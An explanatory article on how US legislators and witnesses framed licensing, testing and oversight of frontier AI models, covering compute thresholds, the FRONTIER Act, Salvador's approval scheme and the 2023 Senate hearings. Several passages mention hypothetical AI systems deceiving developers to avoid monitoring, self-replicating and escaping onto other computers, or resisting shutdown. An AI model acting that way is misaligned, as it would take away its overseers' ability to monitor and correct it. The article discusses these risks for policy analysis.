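# How legislators frame and respond to calls for licensing and oversight of powerful AI models

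## What licensing and oversight of AI models would mean

Through licensing and oversight, a government can supervise the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, for example, runs on one. Since 2023, witnesses before the US Congress and other legislatures have asked for laws that would make developers publish safety plans, register, submit to tests or obtain a permit. They fear that a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks, or act against its operators' intentions in a way they could not stop. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, though several states had passed less strict laws.

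### How a law picks out a frontier model

Most proposals cover only "frontier" models. A common definition, given in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), is highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also includes models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Both definitions shift whenever someone releases a better model, which is awkward in a statute because a company has to know on a given day whether the law applies to it. Legislators have therefore looked for a criterion based on a measurable quantity.

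Their usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training the model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm. Neither relationship is reliable, and in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, but they defend it as a first filter because it is easy to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), no known model had crossed the higher threshold as of February 2025.

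*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate compute before training starts and the owner of a data centre can check the figure. But compute does not indicate how widely people will use a model, and the report advises against relying on it alone. The report is even less favourable to thresholds based on developer size, since a small firm can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did.

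The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines compute and financial thresholds. It covers developers whose compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and their duties depend on their revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A small firm with a powerful model would therefore fall under the bill but have only its lightest duties.

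Tested capability would be the most direct criterion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use it in their safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how these policies trigger stronger controls when a model reaches a set level of capability. But legislators cannot use a capability test to decide who needs permission to train a model, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

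### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Disclosure is a duty to publish. Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the day of its release. Registration is a duty to tell the state that a model or developer exists, and it does not require the state's permission. Writers on AI policy do not always distinguish registration from licensing. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) classes the licensing powers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as registration, although the FDA can refuse to approve a drug. Incident reporting is a duty to tell the state when something has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring.

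*Auditing of AI* (2024) compares an outside audit of an AI system to a financial audit, with the auditor checking the system for robustness and compliance instead of checking transactions for legality. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an annual audit of whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. Passing that audit means little if the framework is weak, so the bill also provides for federal minimum requirements and, for the largest developers, a further assessment by private verifiers that the US Department of Commerce would license.

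Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release, for instance by checking whether it gives a novice real help in growing a pathogen. If a statute requires testing but attaches no consequence to a bad result, the developer may release the model anyway.

Under a licensing system, a developer may not train or release a covered model until the state approves, so it cannot proceed if the regulator does not respond. With emergency suspension, the developer may proceed unless an official intervenes. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after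 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas a licence applicant has to prove its own case. Ranking these two measures by severity is only approximate, since a short suspension may burden a company less than a refused licence. A ban is more severe than either because it forbids a class of models outright, whatever evidence of safety a developer offers.

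### Approval regulation in "Certified Safe"

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes in detail what licensing frontier models might involve. Cole Salvador wrote the report as a Harvard undergraduate, with funding from the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory. He calls his approach "approval regulation", under which a firm may not sell a product, and in some cases may not even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. He models it mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. In his scheme, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would approve the model itself, not the applications that other firms build on it, and only for a stated setting. Approval for use by a company's own staff would not cover release to the public.

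The process has five phases. In the first, the company talks informally with the regulator and reports how much compute it plans to use. If that exceeds 10²⁶ operations, it must then apply for authorization to train. The application describes the model and its data, the training timeline, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. In it, the company also predicts how the model will score on tests at set points during training, with a margin of error. The company has reason to be accurate, because predicting too high means paying for security it does not need and predicting too low risks a forced pause.

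During training, inspectors compare the predictions with the results. The regulator could stop the run if a model matched the state of the art a third of the way through, with large gains still to come. Meanwhile, the regulator leads the drafting of the "certification basis", the list of requirements the model must meet, and the company leads the drafting of a plan of experiments to show that it meets them. Such requirements can be exact. In aviation, for example, a twin-engine airliner must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet after take-off.

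In the fourth phase, the company runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the company can alter the model and redo many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release. Approval comes with written conditions. In the last phase, after release, the company reports incidents and takes part in periodic retesting, and the regulator carries out inspections and can withdraw the certificate.

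Salvador grades twelve obstacles as "shallow", "blurry" or "deep", and rates five as deep. The first of these is evasion. A company could certify one model and release another, or quietly use an uncertified model in-house. He notes that Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and that regulators learned the truth from an employee who defied his supervisors.

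Two more problems with licensing concern the evidence that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows what list of requirements would establish a model's safety, and no tests are reliable enough to show that a model meets each one. Aviation regulators learned from decades of accidents, but frontier AI has a short history and may fail in ways no one has listed.

The fourth is that the compute threshold goes out of date. Salvador cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, what took 10²⁶ operations in mid-2024 would take about an eighth of that two years later, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold. At the same time, cheaper chips let more firms cross it, which adds to the regulator's workload. The first trend is a reason to lower the threshold, and the second is a reason to raise it. The FRONTIER Act lets officials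 raise its thresholds but gives them no power to lower them.

The last is delay. He says no lead in the industry lasts longer than a year, so even modest paperwork could make American firms lose their advantage over Chinese ones. He worries less about small companies, which he thinks subsidies could protect, and only briefly mentions regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The FDA's funding gives some reason to take capture seriously, since industry fees supply slightly more than half of its budget for medical product safety.

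Salvador concludes that none of these obstacles seems insurmountable. That is probably true of evasion and delay, which other industries have managed to some extent. It is harder to accept for the two problems of evidence, because a licence is only as reliable as the test behind it. His main example is the FAA, which he credits with a record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

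### Liability, the rival approach

Liability leaves developers free to build models but makes them pay if harm follows. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whom Salvador cites for the opposing view, wants AI governance to centre on tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm. The attraction of this approach is that nobody has to define a safe model in advance. A legislature can strengthen it by enacting a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

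Salvador objects that a victim would struggle to prove negligence in the making of something so poorly understood, and that a firm which followed industry custom would probably escape liability, however weak the custom. His best point is that a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, so the threat of damages deters it only up to the point of bankruptcy. The dispute therefore depends largely on which harms one has in mind. Liability does much to address harms that a solvent company can compensate, but it arrives too late for mass death, where Salvador would keep it only as a supplement to approval.

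### One developer under each rule

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations from January to May and a public release in September. Each instrument, taken alone, would require the following of the company.

| Instrument | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks | By the September release |
| Registration | Give its name, and perhaps the planned model, to an agency | Before January, if the law covers planned runs |
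| Incident reporting | Tell the agency if, say, a thief copies the weights | From the start of training onward |
| Audit | Open its records to an outside checker | Every year, whatever the release date |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Test for dangerous capabilities and hand over the results | June to August |
| Licence | Win permission to train, then permission to release | Before January, and again before September |
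| Emergency suspension | Stop work on an official's order | At any time |
| Ban | Abandon the run | Before January |
| Liability | Pay damages if a court finds it responsible | After the harm, perhaps years later |

Suppose that in July the company's own testers find that the model gives real help with making a pathogen. Under a disclosure rule, the company writes this up and may still release the model in September. Under a rule that only requires testing, the agency also knows about the finding, but the release can go ahead. If the agency has a power of suspension, an official has about two months to notice the problem, make a finding and defend it. Under a licence, the company must fix the model or accept a narrower release before it can go ahead. If the weights were stolen in April, only a rule that applies before training, such as a training licence with security conditions, could have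 made the company guard them better in time. This is Salvador's main reason for wanting to require approval before training in January as well as before release in September.

### Hearings, bills and framing

Members of Congress often first encounter these ideas in hearings. A committee's chair picks the subject and date, and the chair's staff invite most of the witnesses, though the minority party can usually invite at least one. Most witnesses come willingly, but a committee can subpoena them. Some committees put witnesses under oath, but knowingly lying to Congress is a crime even without an oath. Each witness files a written statement, speaks for about five minutes and takes questions from members in short turns. Members may then send written "questions for the record", and the answers can be more exact than spoken testimony. Salvador quotes one such written response, in which OpenAI's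 chief executive, Sam Altman, supports licensing. Hearings do not make law, and their witnesses are a poor sample of expert opinion because whoever invites them largely decides which remedies members will hear about.

Bills go first to committee, and most never get further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracks the FRONTIER Act, shows that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that it was referred to two House committees the same day. A committee chair can block a bill by leaving it off the agenda. If the committee approves it, the full House can normally pass it by simple majority. Passing the Senate is harder. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but otherwise supporters generally need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before a final vote. Both chambers must pass the same text, which becomes law if the president signs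 it or two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Bills lapse if they are still pending when a two-year Congress ends, as the current one does on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them.

A federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would not affect state laws that protect minors or general state laws. Members who want one national rule may support a bill because of such a clause, while members whose own states have already legislated may oppose it.

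Framing is the choice of which features of a problem to stress. Even an accurate frame makes some remedies look natural and others out of place. Salvador opens with a liquid medicine that an American firm sold in 1937 without testing it for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A licence for AI looks sensible to a reader who starts from that story. A senator who starts from competition with China will see the same licence as months of delay, and one who believes that nobody can stop the technology may see little point in it.

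## The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

Much of the early argument in Congress over licensing took place at two hearings of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, on 16 May and 25 July 2023. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, also called for a licensing regime that year. He testified to Congress at least three times between March and June, and most likely made the request on 19 April, before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity.

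Theft was central to Matheny's fears that day. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), RAND's summary of the testimony, he said he lost sleep over AI-developed cyber weapons and bioweapons for which the country had no reliable defences. He thought these would most likely come from a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology and chips. He also warned of large-scale disinformation, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). The risk of theft is a reason to prefer a training licence with security conditions to a test only before release.

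The trade newspaper Defense Daily reported that Matheny and the other two witnesses thought a pause on developing models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would be neither feasible nor militarily advisable. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, asked the witnesses for ideas that lawmakers could use to draft legislation and, according to the news site MeriTalk, gave them 30 to 60 days.

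### Altman's proposal

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee, opened the May hearing with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his floor speeches. Thirteen senators attended. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI methods. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

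At first Altman said only that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. His later answers were firmer. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence, and proposed an AI agency that could issue and revoke licences. Altman replied that an agency should clearly have that power.

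Altman gave the fullest version of his plan to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness what rules they would impose as king or queen for a day. He proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". It would set safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model could replicate itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

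Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked what threshold the law should use. Altman said training compute would be the easiest criterion, and that officials would have to be able to raise the threshold, and to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named helping to create novel biological agents and persuading or manipulating people.

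The second example is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, earlier in the hearing. When she doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, he answered that licences were for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and that today's models did not need them. Yet he had also named the persuasive power of existing models as one of his greatest concerns, and Marcus cited a paper, not yet peer reviewed, which found that chatbots with opinions changed their users' views. A persuasion threshold, read literally, might have covered GPT-4. Altman was improvising, and he offered to send Ossoff a more careful answer, but the exchange shows how much of a licensing law depends on a definition its supporters had not yet written.

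Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them before. One possible motive is that a licence can keep competitors out. Altman addressed this by saying that the rules should be strictest for OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, and should leave room for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. He also told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat worried about corporate concentration, that one advantage of having few leading firms was that the government would have fewer to watch. That is true, but it means the regulator's job is easiest when those firms face little competition. Exempting small firms answers only part of the worry, because a start-up that succeeded would outgrow the exemption and need a licence just as it began to challenge the firms that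 already held one.

Blumenthal was still impressed by Altman, telling reporters that he was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, the newsletter article that quotes this remark, said Altman's plan was not "ready for prime time". Altman had moved away from mandatory approval by the time he testified to the Senate again in 2025.

### Drug approval and "precision regulation"

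Marcus wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the FDA requires for drugs. A developer would have to make a "safety case" explaining why its product's benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge the case. After release, an agency would monitor the product and could recall it. He also asked for public funding for research into trustworthy AI, and for a Cabinet-level organisation to coordinate the work.

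Marcus's trigger for review differed from Altman's. He was concerned about products that reach something like 100 million people without any outside check. He suggested that a company might first release a system to one million or ten million people and discover the problems while it could still contain them. Drug makers similarly test medicines on progressively larger groups of patients. The comparison works well for errors that do a little damage to each of many users, such as bad medical advice, but less well for weapons. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous with a single malicious user, and the first stage of a release might reach that user.

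Montgomery proposed what IBM calls "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, test the system for bias and other effects on the public. She thought the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, took much the same approach.

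Her approach is appealing because much of it could start at once. Agencies that already police lending or hiring understand those fields, and a company that discriminates is responsible whether a person or a program made the decision. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said that the existing agencies lacked resources and many of the necessary legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono, also a Democrat, observed that the same tool can be used to write a joke or commit election fraud, so a regulator could not easily sort general-purpose systems by use. Hirono's objection is the more serious one for frontier models, because they have no single use for a law to classify.

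Under questioning, Montgomery moved some way towards the other witnesses. When Graham asked whether the technology needed its own agency, she said she did not think so, but allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. When Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she said "absolutely". Senators could have quoted either answer as IBM's position, although the answers may have differed because Graham asked about regulating the technology and Booker about monitoring it.

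### Social media, the printing press and the atom bomb

Blumenthal repeatedly brought up social media, saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment" and that children had been harmed as a result. Durbin said his committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children online only the week before, after the problem had gone almost two decades without attention. Coons, Graham, Booker and Marcus also cited the history of social media.

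Altman thought the comparison misleading. He told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that ChatGPT helps one person produce text, which does damage only when it spreads through social media or elsewhere, so the remedy must be different. The senators' analogy is a stronger argument for acting early than for choosing between licences, labels and lawsuits. The remedy it did suggest was liability. Several senators regretted Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and did not want AI companies to have the same protection.

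Blumenthal's other great fear was unemployment. He read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied that he expected GPT-4 to automate some jobs away entirely and better ones to replace them. Marcus, another witness, said he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", but he did not explain how. Near the end, Marcus remarked that the hearing had hardly touched on long-term risk.

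Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us". He said nobody knew, and that the answer was partly up to Congress and the public. Altman chose the printing press in his opening statement, but said people would have to work together to make it so.

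Graham extended the nuclear comparison from weapons to energy. He said the bomb had put a cloud over humanity, but nuclear power might help against climate change, and the country allows it under licence. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, used the same example. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global oversight, and Marcus wanted a neutral international body for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hawley, who had brought up the bomb, was sceptical of new agencies by the end of the hearing. People who used the nuclear comparison favoured quite different remedies, which is some evidence that a frame does not determine what a legislator will support.

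Durbin said that Congress was not designed to handle rapid technological change, and that the Senate in particular existed to slow things down. He meant this as a humbling fact, not a reason to do nothing. It is also one of the better arguments for an agency, since an agency can revise a technical threshold without waiting for a new statute. Welch concluded that because Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology, it "absolutely" had to have an agency.

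### For and against a new agency

The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Their remarks support this, though Graham and Welch were the most definite. Welch had introduced a bill to create a digital commission while in the House, and planned to reintroduce it with Michael Bennet of Colorado. Booker compared AI to the car, which several federal agencies regulate. He thought nobody could reverse AI's arrival, but he still wanted oversight.

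Durbin hoped for "a great U.S. agency" but asked what it could do about systems from abroad. Altman answered that the United States had unusual leverage because advanced models need scarce chips and few companies can build them. He said Washington could therefore set standards that other countries would need to adopt. This seems more plausible for countries that depend on American technology than for China, and Graham warned that any arrangement that left China out would never quite work.

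Blumenthal's doubts came from his 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general. He told witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless those agencies had money and scientific expertise. He said one could think of five failures for every regulatory success, and he included the FDA. He was objecting more to a weak agency than to agencies in general, but his objection matters a lot for licensing. An understaffed agency can still publish the safety reports that companies send it, but if it has to approve models, it must either delay them or approve ones it doesn't understand.

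Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting people sue instead. Congress would create a federal right of action for anyone harmed by generative AI, including through class actions. Marcus did not want to rule lawsuits out, but he replied that litigation could take a decade or more and that existing law left gaps, for example over mass-produced misinformation, where no single false statement matters much. Montgomery said that IBM had long favoured tying liability to a standard of reasonable care.

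Hawley's remedy covers only some of the dangers he listed, which included job losses, invasion of privacy, the manipulation of opinion and the degradation of elections. A person can sue a company for misusing their private data. It is much harder to imagine how a plaintiff would prove that a chatbot had degraded an election, or what a court would award a worker whose employer had lawfully replaced her with software.

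He also asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, but said he had done so "spiritually, not literally" and would rather hold back deployment until developers had good safety cases. Altman preferred requiring models to meet standards over pausing for a fixed period. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. No witness or senator argued for stopping development, so licensing was the most restrictive measure with any real support at the hearing.

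### The July hearing

At the second hearing, Blumenthal said, "I've come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). He said the agency should also fund research into countermeasures against systems that resist being turned off. He listed a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development among the ideas on which he saw the parties starting to agree. Days earlier, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. Blumenthal praised the commitments as a start but criticised them as unspecific and unenforceable. With Hawley, he had also introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230.

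Hawley's nightmare, unlike Blumenthal's, was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. He questioned Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about Google's stake in the company. This concern fits awkwardly with licensing, which restricts who may build the most capable systems, but Hawley still joined Blumenthal in proposing a licensing framework that September.

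Only five senators attended the July hearing, compared with thirteen in May, and the testimony was more alarming. Amodei focused on biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that this helps to prevent attacks. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying the problem and found that existing AI tools could fill in some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same rate, Amodei expected a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of them within two to three years, which would allow many more people to attempt large-scale attacks.

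He asked for three things. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on companies' servers. New models should have to pass rigorous safety tests, including tests by third parties and government security experts, before companies could release them to the public. And Congress should fund research into measurement, partly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He told senators who feared that regulation would help China that the supply-chain controls would preserve America's lead, which would give it time to impose strict tests on its own companies.

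Amodei's testing regime would forbid the release of a model until it passed, which amounts to a licence for release, though he did not use that word. Developers would not need permission to train a model. He also admitted a serious difficulty with the tests, since developers could not easily find all of a system's bad behaviours without first deploying it widely, which would create the very risk the tests were meant to prevent.

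Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, spoke mainly about losing control of systems more capable than people. He and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might arrive within "a few years or decades". Its arrival within five years would be especially worrying, he said, because governments would have too little time to prepare. Harm might come from malicious users, or from a system that developed strategies its makers never intended.

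Bengio made the most direct call for licensing. He wanted governments to license the people and organisations that work on powerful systems, give them standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, allow independent audits, and restrict systems that posed unacceptable risks. He wanted governments to begin within months. He also said they should spend far more on safety research, and on countermeasures against "rogue AIs" in case regulation failed. That work would take place in several secure laboratories under multilateral oversight. In reply to a question about elections, he added that governments should stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, because anyone can cheaply retrain a public model for a task such as trolling. His licensing proposal would therefore limit access to models, whereas Altman had argued for protecting room for open-source work.

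Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent much of the previous decade studying how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He began with the familiar example of social media companies, which had trained algorithms to maximise clicks. The algorithms had learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. He called this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. He thought the problem was worse with large language models, because nobody knew what objectives they had picked up from imitating people.

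Russell supported licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international body. He also proposed giving people an absolute right to know whether they are talking to a machine, banning algorithms that can decide to kill a human being, and requiring developers to build in a kill switch, to be used if a system breaks into other computers or replicates itself. He wanted regulators to recall systems that break the rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists build biological weapons. He considered it "no excuse" for developers to say they could not prevent such behaviour. He expected that researchers would one day build provably safe AI and that governments could then require it.

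### Risks and remedies compared

Some of the dangers already existed in 2023. Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to write a post about long queues at a Minnesota polling place, and the post sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Marcus described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Other dangers were predicted from early test results or from reasoning about systems that nobody had yet built.

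| Danger | State of the evidence in 2023 | Main remedies requested |
|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation and fake voices | Senators had produced examples themselves | Labels on generated material; disclosure that a user is talking to a machine |
| False or harmful advice | Witnesses described actual cases | Marcus's review before mass release; Russell's recall power; lawsuits |
| Job losses | Mostly a forecast | Training for workers; unspecified government action |
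| Biological misuse | Partial help in Anthropic's study; the rest a forecast | Amodei's tests before release and supply-chain controls |
| Loss of control | A forecast | Bengio's licences and countermeasures; Russell's kill switch; Altman's tests for self-replication |

Most of the lighter remedies in the table address harms that people could already see. When Altman proposed labelling generated images in May, Hirono told him that Congress did not need a whole licensing scheme for that. The case for licences rested mainly on forecasts, as Altman himself presented it. This created a political difficulty for supporters of licensing, because the harms that senators knew from their own staff's experiments and their constituents' complaints gave them a reason to pass narrower laws, while they had to trust experts about the dangers that would justify a licence.

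The gap between the senators' fears and the licensing proposals was widest on jobs. Blumenthal called unemployment his biggest nightmare, and Hawley put it first on his list, but no witness proposed a licence condition to protect workers. Montgomery talked about IBM's training programmes. A test for dangerous capabilities would not stop a safe and useful system from taking over someone's work. Hawley insisted that the losses were not speculative and cited 7,800 jobs at IBM, though he also said that the company was "potentially" laying those people off.

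The remedy matched the risk of biological misuse much better, since a good enough test before release might reveal that a model supplied the missing steps. Someone who stole a model, as in Matheny's example, could still avoid the test. Amodei's supply-chain proposal partly addressed that gap because it included securing models on company servers.

Russell wanted a kill switch that would operate once a system had broken into other computers or copied itself, but by then there may be copies that the switch does not reach. It would be least dependable against the kind of system Blumenthal had just described, one that resists being turned off. The switch makes sense as a backstop, and Russell offered it as one of several measures. For prevention he relied on provable safety, which did not yet exist for systems like ChatGPT, so a law requiring it immediately would have banned them.

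### The dated forecasts

Amodei made the clearest forecast whose deadline has passed. His window of two to three years after the hearing ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. The safeguards were a precaution, not a finding that the model could supply every step, but they fit the direction of the forecast and came slightly before the window opened. Whether any model can now fill in all the missing pieces is difficult to settle. Good answers on a written test do not prove that a novice could do the laboratory work, and researchers cannot test this directly by letting volunteers finish a real weapon. The absence of an attack would not refute Amodei, since he predicted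 only that people would have the ability to carry one out.

Several senators and witnesses feared that AI-generated disinformation would harm the 2024 election. They were right about the method. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Nobody has shown that such fakes changed the result in November. No witness said how much disinformation to expect, so the forecast cannot be judged simply right or wrong.

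Altman told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. The company released GPT-5 in August 2025, which is consistent with his statement but does not show when training began. Marcus thought that much greater self-improvement in AI systems might come in two years or in twenty, which would be anywhere from 2025 to 2043. Bengio was worried by the possibility of human-level AI within five years, or by July 2028.

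## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework of September 2023

Six weeks after the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page plan for a law that would license developers of powerful AI models. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, has five headings: licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and protection of consumers and children. It lists what a law should do but contains no statutory text.

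### The five clauses

An independent oversight body would run a licensing system for companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, or models used in high-risk situations, with facial recognition as the example. The first group roughly matches the frontier developers. The second could include a small vendor with a cheap model, because it depends on how the model is used rather than how powerful it is.

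To get a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance (control over the data it collects and trains on) and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit any company that applied.

It is unclear how strict the licensing would have been. The clause is headed "licensing", but its first sentence only requires companies to "register", and the document does not say when the oversight body could refuse or withdraw a licence. The conditions also apply to a company's programmes rather than a model's test results. On a literal reading, a developer could meet them by testing a model, whatever the tests found. Altman had asked in May for tests that a model must pass. The senators probably meant something closer to his version, but a bill would have had to say so explicitly.

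The same body would report on economic effects such as job losses and cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture and the "revolving door" of officials moving between a regulator and the firms it oversees.

The liability clause would let both the oversight body and private individuals sue a company when its AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI companies, and would directly ban some harms, including sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of real people without their consent.

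The national security clause would use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia, other adversaries, and countries that commit gross human rights violations. The transparency clause would require developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents. The last clause would give people notice when AI makes an important decision about them, a right to have a human review it, and control over their personal data. It would also set "strict limits" on generative AI involving children, but does not specify them.

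### Where the clauses came from

Cecilia Kang (2023) wrote in the New York Times article *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* that the senators drew their proposals from the two earlier hearings. Blumenthal later said he could tie the framework's proposals to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses, but he did not do so in public that day. The record therefore shows that the hearings influenced the framework as a whole, but not that any particular witness was responsible for a particular clause.

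Several clauses also have an earlier source. On 7 June, between the two hearings, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023) set out five principles: a right to sue, protection of personal data, age limits, a block on AI trade with China, and licences for those who work on generative models. All five reappear in the framework in some form, though its "strict limits" for children are vaguer than an age limit. The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley’s solution to concerns about artificial intelligence?* (2023) noted that Hawley had recommended lawsuits against technology companies since he entered Congress in 2019.

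| Clause | Closest earlier request | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for general-purpose models | Altman in May; Bengio and Russell in July | Influence is likely, since Hawley proposed licences three weeks after hearing Altman |
| Testing before deployment | Altman, Marcus and Amodei | Resemblance; all three wanted a model to satisfy some standard |
| Licences for high-risk uses | Montgomery's strictest rules for the riskiest uses | Resemblance; she did not want a new agency |
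| Conflict-of-interest rules | Hawley's warning in May about captured agencies | Probably Hawley's own condition |
| Role for state attorneys general | None needed | Blumenthal credited his and Hawley's years in that office |
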